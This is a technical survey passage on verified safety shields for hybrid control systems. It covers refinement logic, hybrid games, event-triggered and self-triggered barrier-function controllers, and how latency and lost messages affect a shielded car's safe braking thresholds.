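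The comparison makes refinement look somewhat better than it should, because Loos and Platzer simplified the model to fit. They fixed the braking force, which the original allowed to vary, and removed a branch that let a stopped car remain stopped. The car's programs above also lack this branch. Once the car has stopped, a = −B would make its speed negative, so the model does not let time pass until the car accelerates. Loos and Platzer argue informally that a stopped car cannot run into the one in front.

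They worked in the older prover KeYmaera, and nobody had implemented the refinement logic itself until *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) gave it new axioms. The original rules were patterns with side conditions, and a prover would have needed code to check each one. The new axioms are a finite list of concrete formulas, and a single substitution rule produces all their instances. Adding them to the core of KeYmaera X took about 300 lines of code and four hours. A small core matters because a bug there could let the prover certify an unsafe controller.

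The 2024 version also changed what refinement means. In the original logic, x′ = 2 and x′ = 9 were equivalent because both can reach the same values if they run for long enough. The new logic also records the rate of change, so it distinguishes them. Prebet and Platzer prove that an algorithm can decide this stricter form of refinement for a class of programs that includes the event-triggered and clocked templates. Among other conditions, the controllers must not contain loops, and any result of running the event-triggered controller twice in a row must also be possible by running it once.

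A program can include a clock variable and still be unrealistic. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (Foster, Huerta y Munive and Struth, 2019) verifies a thermostat that takes a reading at least every τ minutes. The model also stops the heating or cooling when the temperature would reach its limit, so it assumes that a reading arrives by then. A controller with a fixed period of τ may not take a reading in time.

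### When an opponent also makes choices

The box modality requires a property to hold whatever the program's nondeterministic choices turn out to be. A designer who already has a guard can therefore model an opponent with such choices, for example by letting the wind take any value within some range in each round. Asking whether a suitable guard exists is a different problem, because the controller and the opponent then make choices with opposing goals.

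Differential game logic describes such hybrid games with an operator that swaps the roles of the two players. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) defines a game's meaning in this logic, its winning region, as a function that takes the set of states where a player wants to finish and returns the states from which that player can win.

Prebet and Platzer (2024) leave combining refinement with hybrid games to future work and warn that some of their axioms would be unsound for games. One difficulty is that a player may be able to achieve either of two goals but not both. For example, a controller that may set x to −1 or 1 can make x either negative or positive. In a program without players, two properties that each hold after every run also hold together, and some refinement rules depend on this.

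*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) had already developed a form of refinement for constructive games, in which a proof that a player can win must supply a strategy that a computer can carry out. To remain sound, its rules restrict how one step of a game can rely on the step before. When two sequences are compared, the comparison of their second parts may use what the first part established only if the controller makes no choices in the first part. Otherwise, the comparison of the second parts must hold in every state. The rule for loops is also limited to programs without the controller's choices. These restrictions affect the most important of the four changes, because replacing the boundary with a time limit is valid only after the controller has checked its guard and chosen an action.

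They also prove a result that suggests a way around this. Once they know a winning strategy, they can write it into the game, which leaves an ordinary hybrid program in which only the opponent still has choices. The program keeps the safety property the strategy guaranteed. In principle, a designer could apply the four changes to this program, but the last change would have to work against everything the opponent can do during a hold.

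Players in ordinary hybrid games cannot influence a differential equation while it runs. According to *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, a research page by Platzer's group, games that allow this belong to a larger class called differential hybrid games. The game behind the sampled winning region is in this class because the opponent may act at any moment.

The general problem still appears to be open. In August 2026, the only paper on refinement in the group's list of publications on hybrid games was the one from 2020. Recent work has taken other directions. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) computes policies for hybrid games, and *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) adds a third player. Prebet and Platzer's 2026 paper lists communicating programs as future work and does not mention games.

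### From the guard to the shield

In the clocked program, the controller may either brake or accelerate whenever the guard is true, and the proof covers both choices. A learning agent can therefore make the decision, however badly it has been trained. At each reading, the shield evaluates

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

If the agent proposes to accelerate and the test succeeds, the shield passes the action on. Otherwise it brakes. Braking has no guard in the program, so the shield always has a safe action available.

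Suppose T = 0.5 s and the agent always tries to accelerate. At one reading, the car is 60 metres from the line and travelling at 20 m/s. The test requires 65.375 metres, so the shield brakes. While the car brakes, h stays at 10 metres, but r_T shrinks as the car slows down. After four periods, the car is 28 metres from the line and travelling at 12 m/s. The test now requires 27.375 metres, so the shield lets the agent accelerate again.

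The proof does not cover actions that the program leaves out, such as coasting. Refinement carries safety over to programs with fewer behaviours, but Prebet and Platzer note that it cannot directly justify adding behaviour. Loos and Platzer's template avoids the problem by allowing any action that passes its own guard. For the car, the action thresholds of the sampled winning region, including the one for coasting, can serve as these guards.

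The car's guard takes only a few multiplications, but a guard that is convenient to prove can be too slow to evaluate. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots when to climb or descend. One formula for a safe instruction refers to all future times, so its purpose is clear but checking it on board is inefficient. Another divides the problem into cases that a computer can check quickly. The two formulas are equivalent only under certain conditions, so replacing one with the other inside the proved program originally took more than 200 proof commands, while Prebet and Platzer needed 16 with refinement.

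The shield's guarantee still depends on the model's assumptions that readings are exact and arrive at most T apart, that actions take effect at once, and that the brakes deliver B. Loos and Platzer point to ModelPlex, a tool that checks at run time whether the verified program could have reached the states that a machine's sensors report. Such a check can reveal a faulty assumption, but sometimes too late. If worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking 50 metres from the line at 20 m/s needs 66.7 metres to stop, so it will cross the line even if the check detects the weak braking almost immediately.

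## Shields that act when a trigger fires

The event-triggered program for the car must react at the exact moment when h reaches zero, which no computer can do. Engineers still build controllers that approximate this behaviour, because a fixed clock has to be fast enough for the most dangerous moment and is needlessly fast the rest of the time.

In event-triggered control, the controller holds its action until the state meets a condition called the event trigger, then computes a new one. In self-triggered control, each time the controller chooses an action, it also chooses when to make its next decision. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) traces these ideas to the 1960s and attributes their revival partly to networked systems, in which devices share limited bandwidth and battery power.

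### What each method has to sense

An event trigger needs a reading of the state at every moment, so it saves computation, messages and changes of action, but not measurements. Nowzari and colleagues consider constant measurement reasonable when a sensor and actuator have no wireless network between them. When readings travel over a shared wireless channel, each one uses a scarce resource. A self-triggered controller needs no readings between decisions, but it must predict the motion from a model.

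Suppose the car is 100 metres from the line at 20 m/s, so h = 50 metres. Accelerating for t seconds uses up 1.5(t² + 20t) metres of reserve, which reaches 50 after 1.55 seconds. A self-triggered shield can therefore let the agent accelerate for 1.55 seconds and then brake, which takes two decisions. A shield with a 0.5-second clock takes four decisions and starts braking after 1.5 seconds, with 1.6 metres of reserve left. An event-triggered shield also brakes after 1.55 seconds, but it does so because it has measured h = 0. If the engine were stronger than the model assumed, the event-triggered shield would brake earlier, while the self-triggered one would brake too late.

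A self-triggered controller must decide more often when it faces an opponent. In the earlier example of a point on a line with ẋ = u + w and |x| ≤ 1, the opponent can double the point's speed or stop it. The controller can safely push away from the nearer edge for (1 + |x|)/2 seconds, so its decisions are between 0.5 and 1 second apart, and it wins from every safe state. A fixed clock needs a period of at most 0.5 seconds, while a controller that waits for the edges has at least a second between switches.

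### A trigger that preserves safety

As before, let e be the difference between the last state the controller used and the present state. With a fresh input the controller satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh. With a held input it satisfies the weaker condition

ḣ ≥ −αh − L|e|,

where L bounds how much an outdated reading can lower ḣ. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, start from a trigger that fires when

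L|e| = σαh,

where σ is a positive constant. Each update resets e to zero, so L|e| never exceeds σαh, and therefore

ḣ ≥ −(1 + σ)αh

at every moment. This is an ordinary barrier condition with a larger constant, so h cannot reach zero from a positive value. The held action may bring the system towards the boundary somewhat faster than a fresh one would, but it cannot take the system across.

The argument does not limit how often the trigger fires, but a real controller needs a minimum inter-event time, which is a positive lower bound on the time between consecutive firings.

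### A safe system that needs ever more updates

Taylor and colleagues construct a system for which this trigger has no such bound. A point moves in the plane according to

ẋ₁ = x₂ + x₁u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₂u,

so it circles the origin at one radian per second while u moves it outwards or inwards. It must stay in the unit disc, so h = 1 − |x|². The controller is u = h/2, which gives ḣ = −|x|²h. The point therefore spirals outwards and approaches the edge of the disc without reaching it.

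Here α = 1, and L is about 2 near the edge. With σ = 0.5, the trigger fires when |e| reaches about h/4. Near the edge the point still moves at a speed of about 1, so |e| grows by about 1 per second and the next update comes after roughly h/4 seconds, or 2.5 milliseconds at h = 0.01. Since h keeps shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 every second, about 14 seconds later the trigger fires every 2.5 nanoseconds.

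After i updates the interval is about 1/i seconds. The intervals shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so this is not Zeno behaviour. A proof that excludes Zeno behaviour is therefore not enough for hardware. *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026) excludes Zeno behaviour for a different class of systems and notes that this result gives no information about how small the intervals may become.

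No fixed clock can keep Cassez and colleagues' automaton safe, but in this example the trigger causes the problem. If the controller holds u = h/2 for T seconds, |x|² grows by a factor of e^(hT), and the point stays in the disc whenever T ≤ 1. The same controller is therefore safe forever on a one-second clock. The trigger fires so often because |e| includes the motion around the disc, which has no effect on h. A trigger that monitored ḣ directly and fired when ḣ = −(1 + σ)h would leave at least σ/(1 + σ) seconds between firings, or a third of a second for σ = 0.5.

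### Why stabilisation escapes the problem

Engineers originally developed triggers like this one for stabilisation, where the controller must bring the state to a target and keep it there. If the target is x = 0, the trigger fires when |e| reaches a fixed fraction σ of |x|. The error tolerance shrinks to zero at the target, as it does at the edge of the disc, but the system also comes to rest at the target, so the error grows more slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

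*Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* makes this precise with a differential equation for the ratio φ = |e|/|x|. As *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025) shows, the ratio grows no faster than the solution of

φ̇ = ℓ(1 + φ)²,

where ℓ is a constant of the system. Solving this from φ = 0 to φ = σ gives a minimum inter-event time of σ/(ℓ(1 + σ)), which does not depend on the distance to the target. The bound can still be too short for a real controller. With ℓ = 100 per second and σ = 0.1, it is 0.9 milliseconds.

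The system can move along the boundary of a safe set at full speed, as the point in the disc does, while h shrinks towards zero.

### Enlarging the safe set

Taylor and colleagues restore a minimum inter-event time by requiring some slack. Suppose the controller satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh + d − L|e|

for some d > 0. The trigger can then wait until L|e| = σd, with 0 < σ ≤ 1, and ḣ ≥ −αh still holds throughout. This threshold does not shrink at the boundary. If the state never moves faster than F, the error takes at least

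τ = σd/(LF)

to reach it.

A controller without this slack can get it by protecting a slightly larger set. Let h_b = h + b, which is non-negative wherever h ≥ −b. Since −αh = −αh_b + αb, the original condition gives h_b a slack of d = αb. Any enlargement b > 0 gives a positive minimum inter-event time, which is proportional to b when b is small. In the disc example with σ = 1, b = 0.01 lets the point reach a radius of 1.005 and guarantees at least 4.4 milliseconds between updates. With b = 0.1, the radius grows to 1.049 and the guarantee to 37 milliseconds. In Taylor and colleagues' simulation, the point stayed in the original disc under both triggers, but the intervals approached zero only under the old one.

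With σ = 1, this bound has the same form as the longest sampling period that *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* allows for the same violation. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a longer interval than periodic sampling allows. Any saving comes from the typical intervals, which can be much longer than the guaranteed minimum.

A shield can protect the original set by being designed for a smaller one. In *Event-Triggered Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Maity and Baras (2018) expand every region the system must avoid by ε and shrink every region it must visit by ε. They design a continuous controller for these stricter requirements, then a trigger that keeps the real run within ε of the ideal one. The method assumes that small deviations from the ideal run die out, and it fails if a region the system must visit is too small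 to shrink by ε.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* combines its inward push with a trigger that monitors the barrier condition itself, which avoids changing the set. Under the paper's assumptions, this gives a minimum inter-event time, and the designer does not have to calculate the constants a periodic controller needs. Like the periodic version, this method does not work for the car.

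### Choosing actions that last

Filters usually make the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. This suits a shield that should interfere as little as possible, but it often leaves the condition with no slack, so a trigger that monitors the condition may fire immediately. Kishida (2023), in *Greedy Synthesis of Event- and Self-Triggered Controls with Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function*, instead requires every new input to satisfy the condition with at least ε to spare. If M is the system's top speed and Λ bounds how fast the slack changes per unit of distance, the slack lasts at least

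ε/(MΛ).

Kishida's self-triggered version uses the same formula but replaces M with the top speed under the chosen action until the next decision. This usually gives a longer interval. The designer can also weight the optimisation towards inputs with more slack, but this makes the corrections stronger.

In a simulation, a mass had to reach a target while avoiding a round region of forbidden positions and speeds. The event-triggered controller made 24 updates in 15 seconds and the self-triggered one made 26. Both kept the mass safe but took longer paths than controllers that updated continuously. The self-triggered controller predicted the state in steps of 0.2 seconds. A controller that updated at every step would have made 75 updates, but Kishida did not test one, so the experiment does not show how few periodic updates would have been enough. The digital version checks its conditions only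 at the predicted steps, not between them.

*Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) describes a filter that draws a bounded region around the current state and picks an input that satisfies its safety condition everywhere in that region. The filter holds this input until the state leaves the region, which fires the trigger. A larger region allows longer holds, but fewer inputs satisfy the condition throughout it.

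### Predicting how long an action stays safe

Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, let the filter choose an input and then calculate a "safe period" for it. If the system starts with speed s and its dynamics have Lipschitz constant K, the state can move at most

(s/K)(e^(Kt) − 1)

in t seconds. From this the controller derives a lower bound on the slack in the barrier condition, and it schedules its next decision before that bound reaches zero.

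In one simulation, a mass started at position 6 with speed 5 and had to stop at −7 without passing −10. A controller with a fixed period of 0.75 seconds let the mass pass −10. The self-triggered controller updated more often as the mass approached the limit, and kept it safe. Near the target, its interval settled at 0.3166 seconds. This is less than half the fixed period, so the comparison does not show whether a fixed-period controller with a similar average rate would also have been safe.

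The constant interval also comes from the stabilisation part of the controller. Yang, Belta and Tron prove a lower limit for that part but not for the safe period. Their method may require continuous updates if the filter picks an input with no slack, as Kishida points out.

When the controller learns the dynamics from data, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020) requires that, with a given probability, h is at least a buffer ζ at the decision times. It then calculates how long the controller can hold an input before h might fall by ζ.

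### Filters that are usually off

A shield can also leave the agent's controller alone until the barrier condition is about to fail. Ong and Ames (2023), in *Intermittent Safety Filters for Event-Triggered Safety Maneuvers*, monitor the slack

Ξ = ḣ + αh

that the agent's own controller would leave under the worst disturbance. The filter switches on when Ξ falls to zero. It then raises h at a rate of at least b, and switches off when Ξ has recovered to c. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the filter from switching on and off in rapid succession. If the system's speed without disturbance is at most B, the disturbance is at most D and Ξ changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, the filter stays off for at least

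c/(Λ(B + D)).

The bound does not cover the time when the filter is on. During that time the theorem assumes continuous control, so a digital version still needs a margin for its sampling period. The theorem also assumes that the filter can raise h, which the car cannot do.

Ong and Ames tested the trigger on a simulated satellite around the asteroid Itokawa, which had to stay between 1.6 and 2.4 asteroid radii from the centre. Each thruster firing changed the velocity instantly, so the filter had no "on" period to simulate. A trigger that waited until the barrier condition was about to fail used 267 firings in 2,400 hours. Firings near the middle of the permitted range usually kept the satellite safe for longer. Another version used pairs of firings, with the second timed to take advantage of this, and needed 215 firings.

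They do not compare either version with a fixed schedule. They describe conventional practice as a two-firing manoeuvre at regular intervals, for example once a day. A daily schedule would take 200 firings over the same time, but it is not known whether it would have kept this satellite safe. The simulation therefore does not establish that either version needs fewer firings than periodic control.

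Similar switching can reduce the number of constraints in a larger controller. In *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a constraint that keeps two robot arms apart becomes active when they come close and stays active until they have moved an additional distance apart.

### Learning when to act

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, train a single policy to choose both an action and the time until its next decision. This interval can be one to eight times a minimum step of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. The reward favours long intervals and low values of a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the state is from its target and should decrease as the system settles.

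Before each hold, a shield uses a linearised model to predict a critical quantity, such as a pendulum's angle, at the end of the interval. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the shield switches to a standard linear controller and shortens the interval to the minimum. The table gives the average time between decisions, in seconds. In the table, classical self-triggering uses the linear controller and chooses the longest interval over which the predicted Lyapunov function falls fast enough.

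| System | Fixed clock at the minimum step | Classical self-triggering | Learned, with shield | Learned, without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.040 | 0.212 | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.281 | 0.222 |

With the shield, the learned intervals were 1.91, 1.45 and 3.51 times as long as the classical ones. The linear controller was stable at the minimum step, but it failed on all three systems within a few seconds when run at a fixed interval about equal to the learned policy's average. The learned policy succeeded by using short intervals when the system was in danger and long ones when it was close to the target. Replacing the shield with a penalty for unsafe choices shortened the intervals by 21 to 52% and allowed safety violations.

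The longer intervals came with much larger movements. Over 50-second runs, the accumulated deviation in the pendulum's angle, measured as the square root of its integrated square, was 0.605 with the learned policy and 0.026 with classical self-triggering. The learned policy's deviation in horizontal position was about 25 times as large for the cart and 16 times as large for the quadrotor. The classical method also has a stricter requirement, since the Lyapunov function must decrease by a certain amount at every step, while the shield only keeps the predicted quantity below a threshold.

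The formal guarantee, which is narrower than the results, is that the Lyapunov function does not increase when the backup controller acts for one minimum step, provided the dynamics are linear and the backup stays within its input limits. This does not ensure that the pendulum's angle stays below the threshold. Haroon and colleagues restrict the method to stabilisation around a known equilibrium. They suggest using barrier functions to extend it to other tasks, which would need a different backup.

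Another experiment used a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, for which the guarantee fails at the chosen minimum step of 0.04 seconds. The learned policy still averaged 0.302 seconds between decisions, and the shield never intervened in the tests. The linear controller crashed after about 0.39 seconds when it ran on a clock with the same average interval.

### A trigger on real hardware

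A digital processor can check a trigger only at intervals, so an event-triggered shield is also a sampled system. If it checks every 10 milliseconds, the car can cross the boundary before the next check. The trigger must therefore fire while the car still has enough margin for 10 milliseconds of acceleration. Under the clocked guard, that margin is about 0.3 metres at 20 m/s. A periodic shield with the same period needs the same margin.

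The trigger can still be useful if the agent decides slowly. Suppose the agent decides twice a second, while a simple check runs every 10 milliseconds and can brake at any time. The agent may then accelerate when it has at least 50.3 metres, but without the faster check it would need at least 65.375 metres.

Polling also guarantees a minimum inter-event time, since two firings are always at least one checking interval apart. *Discrete-Time Event-Triggered Extremum Seeking* (2026) points out that this rules out Zeno behaviour, but that a trigger which fires at every step has no advantage over updating on a fixed schedule. The original trigger for the rotating point would fire at every step once h fell below about 0.04, causing 100 controller updates a second when only one is needed.

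The new action also takes time to compute. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026), the trigger starts the computation, and the system keeps its old action for a fixed time, even if the new one is ready sooner. The trigger therefore has to fire early enough for the old action to remain safe during the wait.

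## Shields that see the state late

Latency is the time between a measurement and the moment when the resulting action takes effect. The margins for holding an action assume that the shield has the state at the moment the action starts, but a shield with latency has only a measurement of an earlier state.

### When delays add up

Sensing, computing and sending the command to the actuator all add latency. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) lists further causes, such as filtering noise out of sensor data and waiting for more urgent tasks to finish.

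*Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020) shows that only the total delay matters if each delay is constant and messages arrive in order. If readings take n steps to arrive and commands take m, an action takes effect n + m steps later than it would without delay. Moving a step of delay from one channel to the other changes when the controller computes its command, but the machine goes through the same states and actions. A strategy that wins with one split therefore wins with any other split of the same total. The command channel must also contain suitable actions at the start, because the machine has to act before the first command based on a reading arrives.

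For example, if the car's sensing takes 0.2 s, its computing 0.1 s and its actuation 0.2 s, the latency is 0.5 s. Latency delays the start of an action, while the sampling period determines how long the action lasts, so the car needs room for both. An engine that builds up force gradually changes the size of the action as well as its timing, so a designer should include that behaviour in the differential equation.

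### The car with one period of latency

Suppose T = 0.5 s and the latency is also 0.5 s. The shield takes a reading when the car is moving at 20 m/s, and the action it chooses will start half a second later and last half a second. Until that action starts, the car carries out the queued action, which the shield chose at the previous reading and can no longer change.

If the queued action has acceleration a, the car will have travelled vT + aT²/2 and reached speed v + aT by the time the new action starts. The shield can apply the undelayed test to this predicted state. The table gives the resulting thresholds, measured from the car's position at the time of the reading.

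| Queued action | Speed when the new action starts | Braking allowed from | Coasting allowed from | Accelerating allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 18 m/s | 50 m | 59 m | 63.875 m |
| Coast | 20 m/s | 60 m | 70 m | 75.375 m |
| Accelerate | 21 m/s | 65.375 m | 75.875 m | 81.5 m |

A shield that does not store the queued action has to assume the worst case, which is acceleration. The car might then accelerate for two periods, covering 10.25 and 10.75 metres, and need another 60.5 metres to stop from 22 m/s, so the shield can allow acceleration only with at least 81.5 metres of road ahead. If the shield stores the queued action and that action is braking, 63.875 metres is enough, so storing it can reduce the required distance by up to 17.625 metres.

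The threshold of 63.875 metres is lower than the undelayed one of 65.375 because the car will have slowed to 18 m/s when the new action starts. A car at the threshold will then be 54.375 metres from the line, exactly the distance the undelayed test requires at that speed. With an exact model, a known queue and no opponent, the shield allows every action that will be safe when it starts.

The winning region now depends on the queue, though. At 60 metres, the car is safe if braking is queued, but it can no longer stop before the line if acceleration is queued. A shield that ignored latency would allow acceleration at 65.375 metres, and if another acceleration were already queued, the car would stop 16.125 metres past the line.

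### Choosing for every possible present state

An opponent can act during the delay, so the shield can no longer determine the current state from the last reading and the queued actions. It can only compute the set of states the system might have reached, and the next action must be safe in every state in that set.

The earlier example of a point on a line, with ẋ = u + w and |x| ≤ r, shows the cost. With n periods of latency, the controller knows its own queued pushes, but the opponent can bring the point to any position in an interval of length 2nT by the time the next push starts. Pushing left for one period is safe if the left end of this interval is at least 2T − r. Pushing right is safe if the right end is at most r − 2T. At least one of these always holds if

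T ≤ r/(n + 2).

Without latency, the limit on T is r/2, as before. One period of latency lowers it to r/3. If T is any longer, the opponent can steer the interval to where neither push is safe, and the controller has no winning states. So latency can eliminate the winning region here, while for the car it only changes which actions are safe and when.

In an example from Larsen and Zimmermann, a controller must schedule a kick in advance so that it lands while a box is at a piston. The box moves along a conveyor belt past a drill and a paint station before reaching the piston, and it spends between 8 and 10 seconds at each of the three. The kick comes either 13 or 22 seconds after the command. The box is certain to be at the piston from 20 to 24 seconds after it reaches the drill, so a 22-second kick commanded when it reaches the drill works. If each stay could last between 6 and 10 seconds,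 the box might leave the piston after only 18 seconds, and neither delay would guarantee success.

### The delayed safety game

Chen and colleagues study this problem on a finite graph where the controller and its opponent take turns. With a delay of δ, the controller sees the play only up to δ moves ago. Since δ counts both players' moves, the controller has about δ/2 actions queued.

In an undelayed safety game, the controller can choose its action from the current state alone. Under delay, it may also need a record of the actions it has already queued. Suppose that in one state, action a leads towards a state where only a is safe, and action b leads towards a state where only b is safe. If the controller observes the first state with one action already queued, it can win by repeating that action. Without a record of which action was queued, it cannot determine which state it is heading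 towards, and either choice may be unsafe.

Adding the queue to the state turns the delayed game into an ordinary one. This multiplies the number of states by the number of possible queues, which is |Σ|^⌈δ/2⌉ if the controller has |Σ| actions. With the car's three actions and a queue of length three, each state becomes 27 states.

Chen and colleagues avoid building this whole game at once. They introduced their method in *What’s to Come is Still Unsure* (2018) and extended it in the 2020 paper. It works as follows:

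1. Solve the game without delay and record every winning action in each state.
2. Increase the delay by one move. If the extra move belongs to the opponent, keep only the actions that win after every move the opponent could make. If it belongs to the controller, add it to the queue and carry over the actions that win afterwards.
3. If a combination of state and queue has no action left, discard it, along with any earlier decision that could lead to it.
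4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the delay reaches δ or the controller can no longer win from the initial state.

The algorithm can discard states early because a state that loses under delay k also loses under delay k + 1. A controller that can win with the longer delay can also win with the shorter one by waiting before it acts. The algorithm finds the most permissive winning strategy if one exists, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the delay δ. It is proportional to δ|S₀||S₁||Σ|^⌈δ/2⌉, where S₀ and S₁ are the states in which the controller and the opponent move.

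Discarding states made the solver much faster in their tests, in which a robot had to avoid a child in a room with obstacles. In a room of 4 by 4 cells, the robot could win with δ = 2 but not with δ = 3. The incremental algorithm established this in 0.25 seconds, while the same solver took 1,059 seconds when the queue was part of the game from the start. SafetySynth, a solver that represents states more compactly, was faster in some larger rooms at short delays. At δ = 5, in a room of 7 by 7 cells with a child who could move only left or down, SafetySynth took 2,225 seconds and the incremental algorithm took 33.

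Delay can also leave both players without a strategy that is certain to win. Suppose the opponent calls heads or tails and the controller must repeat the call. With any delay, the controller has to guess. The opponent cannot be certain to win either, because it does not see the queued guess and the controller may guess correctly every time. A shield has to treat such a state as lost, because soundness requires a guaranteed win.

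The 2020 paper left the exact complexity of these games open. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle and Winter, 2023) proves that they can be translated into delay games and back. In a delay game, one player sees some of the other's moves in advance. Known results about the complexity of delay games and the delays they require therefore carry over.

### Delay-resilient shields in simulation

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) uses the incremental algorithm to build shields. Each shield stores the last observed state and the queued actions, and checks the agent's action against the delayed strategy.

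The paper compares two rules for replacing a forbidden action. One scores states by robustness, the smallest number of steps from a state to an unsafe one. The other scores them by controllability, the longest delay under which the controller can still win from a state. Under either rule, the shield picks the action with the best average score over the possible present states. Robustness takes less computation, and in most states both rules chose the same action.

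In one test in the driving simulator CARLA, two cars approached a crossing. The shield controlled one of them and had to avoid a collision whatever the other did. The game used steps of 0.5 s, positions 2 metres apart and whole-number speeds up to 20 m/s, giving over a million combinations of positions and speeds for the two cars. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for one step of delay, 48 for two and 167 for three. Each extra step multiplied the time by roughly three and a half, so a few more would make the computation long.

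With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and switched on and off more often. It braked for the worst the other car could do, then often released the brakes because the worst did not happen. The shielded car avoided a collision in every tested scenario.

In a second test, the other players were pedestrians who could move a metre in any direction per step. After three steps of delay, a pedestrian could be three metres from the last reported position. The simulation occasionally entered states where the shield's strategy allowed no action, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to discretisation errors. The formal guarantee does not cover those states, but the tests produced no safety violations. The designers had deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking in the game, which may have provided a large enough safety margin to prevent violations.

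The experiment measured the loss of performance in a gridworld where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The table gives results for the robustness-based shield, averaged over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

Three steps of delay lowered the robot's score by 37%, and more than half of that drop came with the first step. The score fell similarly with the controllability-based shield, from 41.3 to 27.5. Part of each drop would occur under any sound shield, because the delay forces the robot to stay further from the child's last known position.

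Cano Córdoba later extended the algorithm to shields that store fewer actions than the delay contains. For each action it doesn't store, such a shield accounts for every action that might have been queued. For the car with two periods of latency and two braking actions queued, a shield that stores both can allow acceleration from 62.375 metres. One that stores only the later action needs 80 metres, and one that stores neither needs 98.375 metres. Storing fewer actions makes the game smaller, so a designer can accept a less permissive shield to reduce computing time.

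### Barrier functions at a predicted state

Barrier functions handle latency much as the car's shield does. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* assumes a latency of n sampling periods. At each reading, the filter simulates the system forward under the n stored inputs, applies its safety condition to the predicted state, and then stores the new input. The safety condition stays the same, so if it is linear in the input without delay, it is also linear with delay.

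The paper combines this with a backup controller, which avoids computing a winning region. A state counts as safe if the backup, holding each input for one period, can bring the system to a small region known to be safe without breaking a constraint on the way. For the car, the backup is braking, and the small region is the set of parked positions short of the line. The theorem requires an accurate model and a system that stays safe during the first n periods, before any computed input arrives.

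When the prediction is inaccurate, the true state could be any of a set of states, and the filter must satisfy its condition for all of them. The paper simplifies this by assuming that two runs which start close together and receive the same inputs do not drift apart. This assumption does not hold for the car, because if the shield underestimates the car's speed by 1 m/s, the error in position grows by half a metre every half second.

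The test system was a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary filter kept it there at 40 updates a second. That filter failed at 20 updates a second, and also with a delay of 30 milliseconds, while the robust filter kept the Segway safe.

The latency may also be uncertain. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, treat the resulting prediction error as a disturbance. Their controller works in continuous time and sets the rate at which the input changes, so that limits on the input can be part of the safety condition. If τ is the delay, the predicted state x_p(t) = x(t + τ) obeys

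ẋ_p = f(x_p, u(t)),

which contains no delay. If the prediction is wrong by at most δ_x, the error changes the rate of the input by at most (L₁ + L₂)δ_x, where L₁ and L₂ bound how sharply the ordinary controller and the safety correction respond to the state. The filter adds a margin that is largest near the boundary and fades inside the safe set.

Late reactions often have to be strong, which can conflict with the actuator's limits. Kiss and colleagues give an exact condition for when a correction can satisfy both the safety constraint and the input limit. The two can conflict only where they require correcting the input in opposite directions. The theory assumes that the controller stores its whole recent input as a continuous signal and updates it continuously, so a digital version would still need a margin for holding the input constant between updates.

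### Late, reordered and lost messages

Network delays usually vary between messages. Chen and colleagues show that the winning region is the same as under a constant delay of δ if every message carries a timestamp and none takes longer than δ. The controller can hold an early reading until it is δ old, and the actuator can hold an early command until its scheduled time, so both behave as if every delay were δ. The region cannot be larger, because in the worst case every message takes the full δ. A shield may still use early readings to allow more actions, since they narrow the set of possible present states.

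The same reasoning covers lost readings as long as the newest one available is never older than δ. Chen and colleagues state separate limits for the delay and for the number of consecutive losses, but the two can combine. If the latest reading due is lost, the controller must use an older one. A designer should therefore limit the age of the newest available reading directly.

A lost command is a different problem, because the machine needs another input to use in its place. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sends h future inputs in each packet. A buffer on the machine applies them one by one until a new packet arrives. If the inputs run out first, the buffer repeats the last one.

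For the car, each packet could contain the chosen action followed by braking. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is at least 65.375 metres from the line when a packet takes effect, it can accelerate for one period and then brake until another packet arrives. It stays safe however many later packets the network loses. With latency, however, the controller also needs confirmation of which packets arrived. Without it, the controller cannot determine whether the car is about to accelerate or brake, and the threshold for accelerating returns to 81.5 metres.

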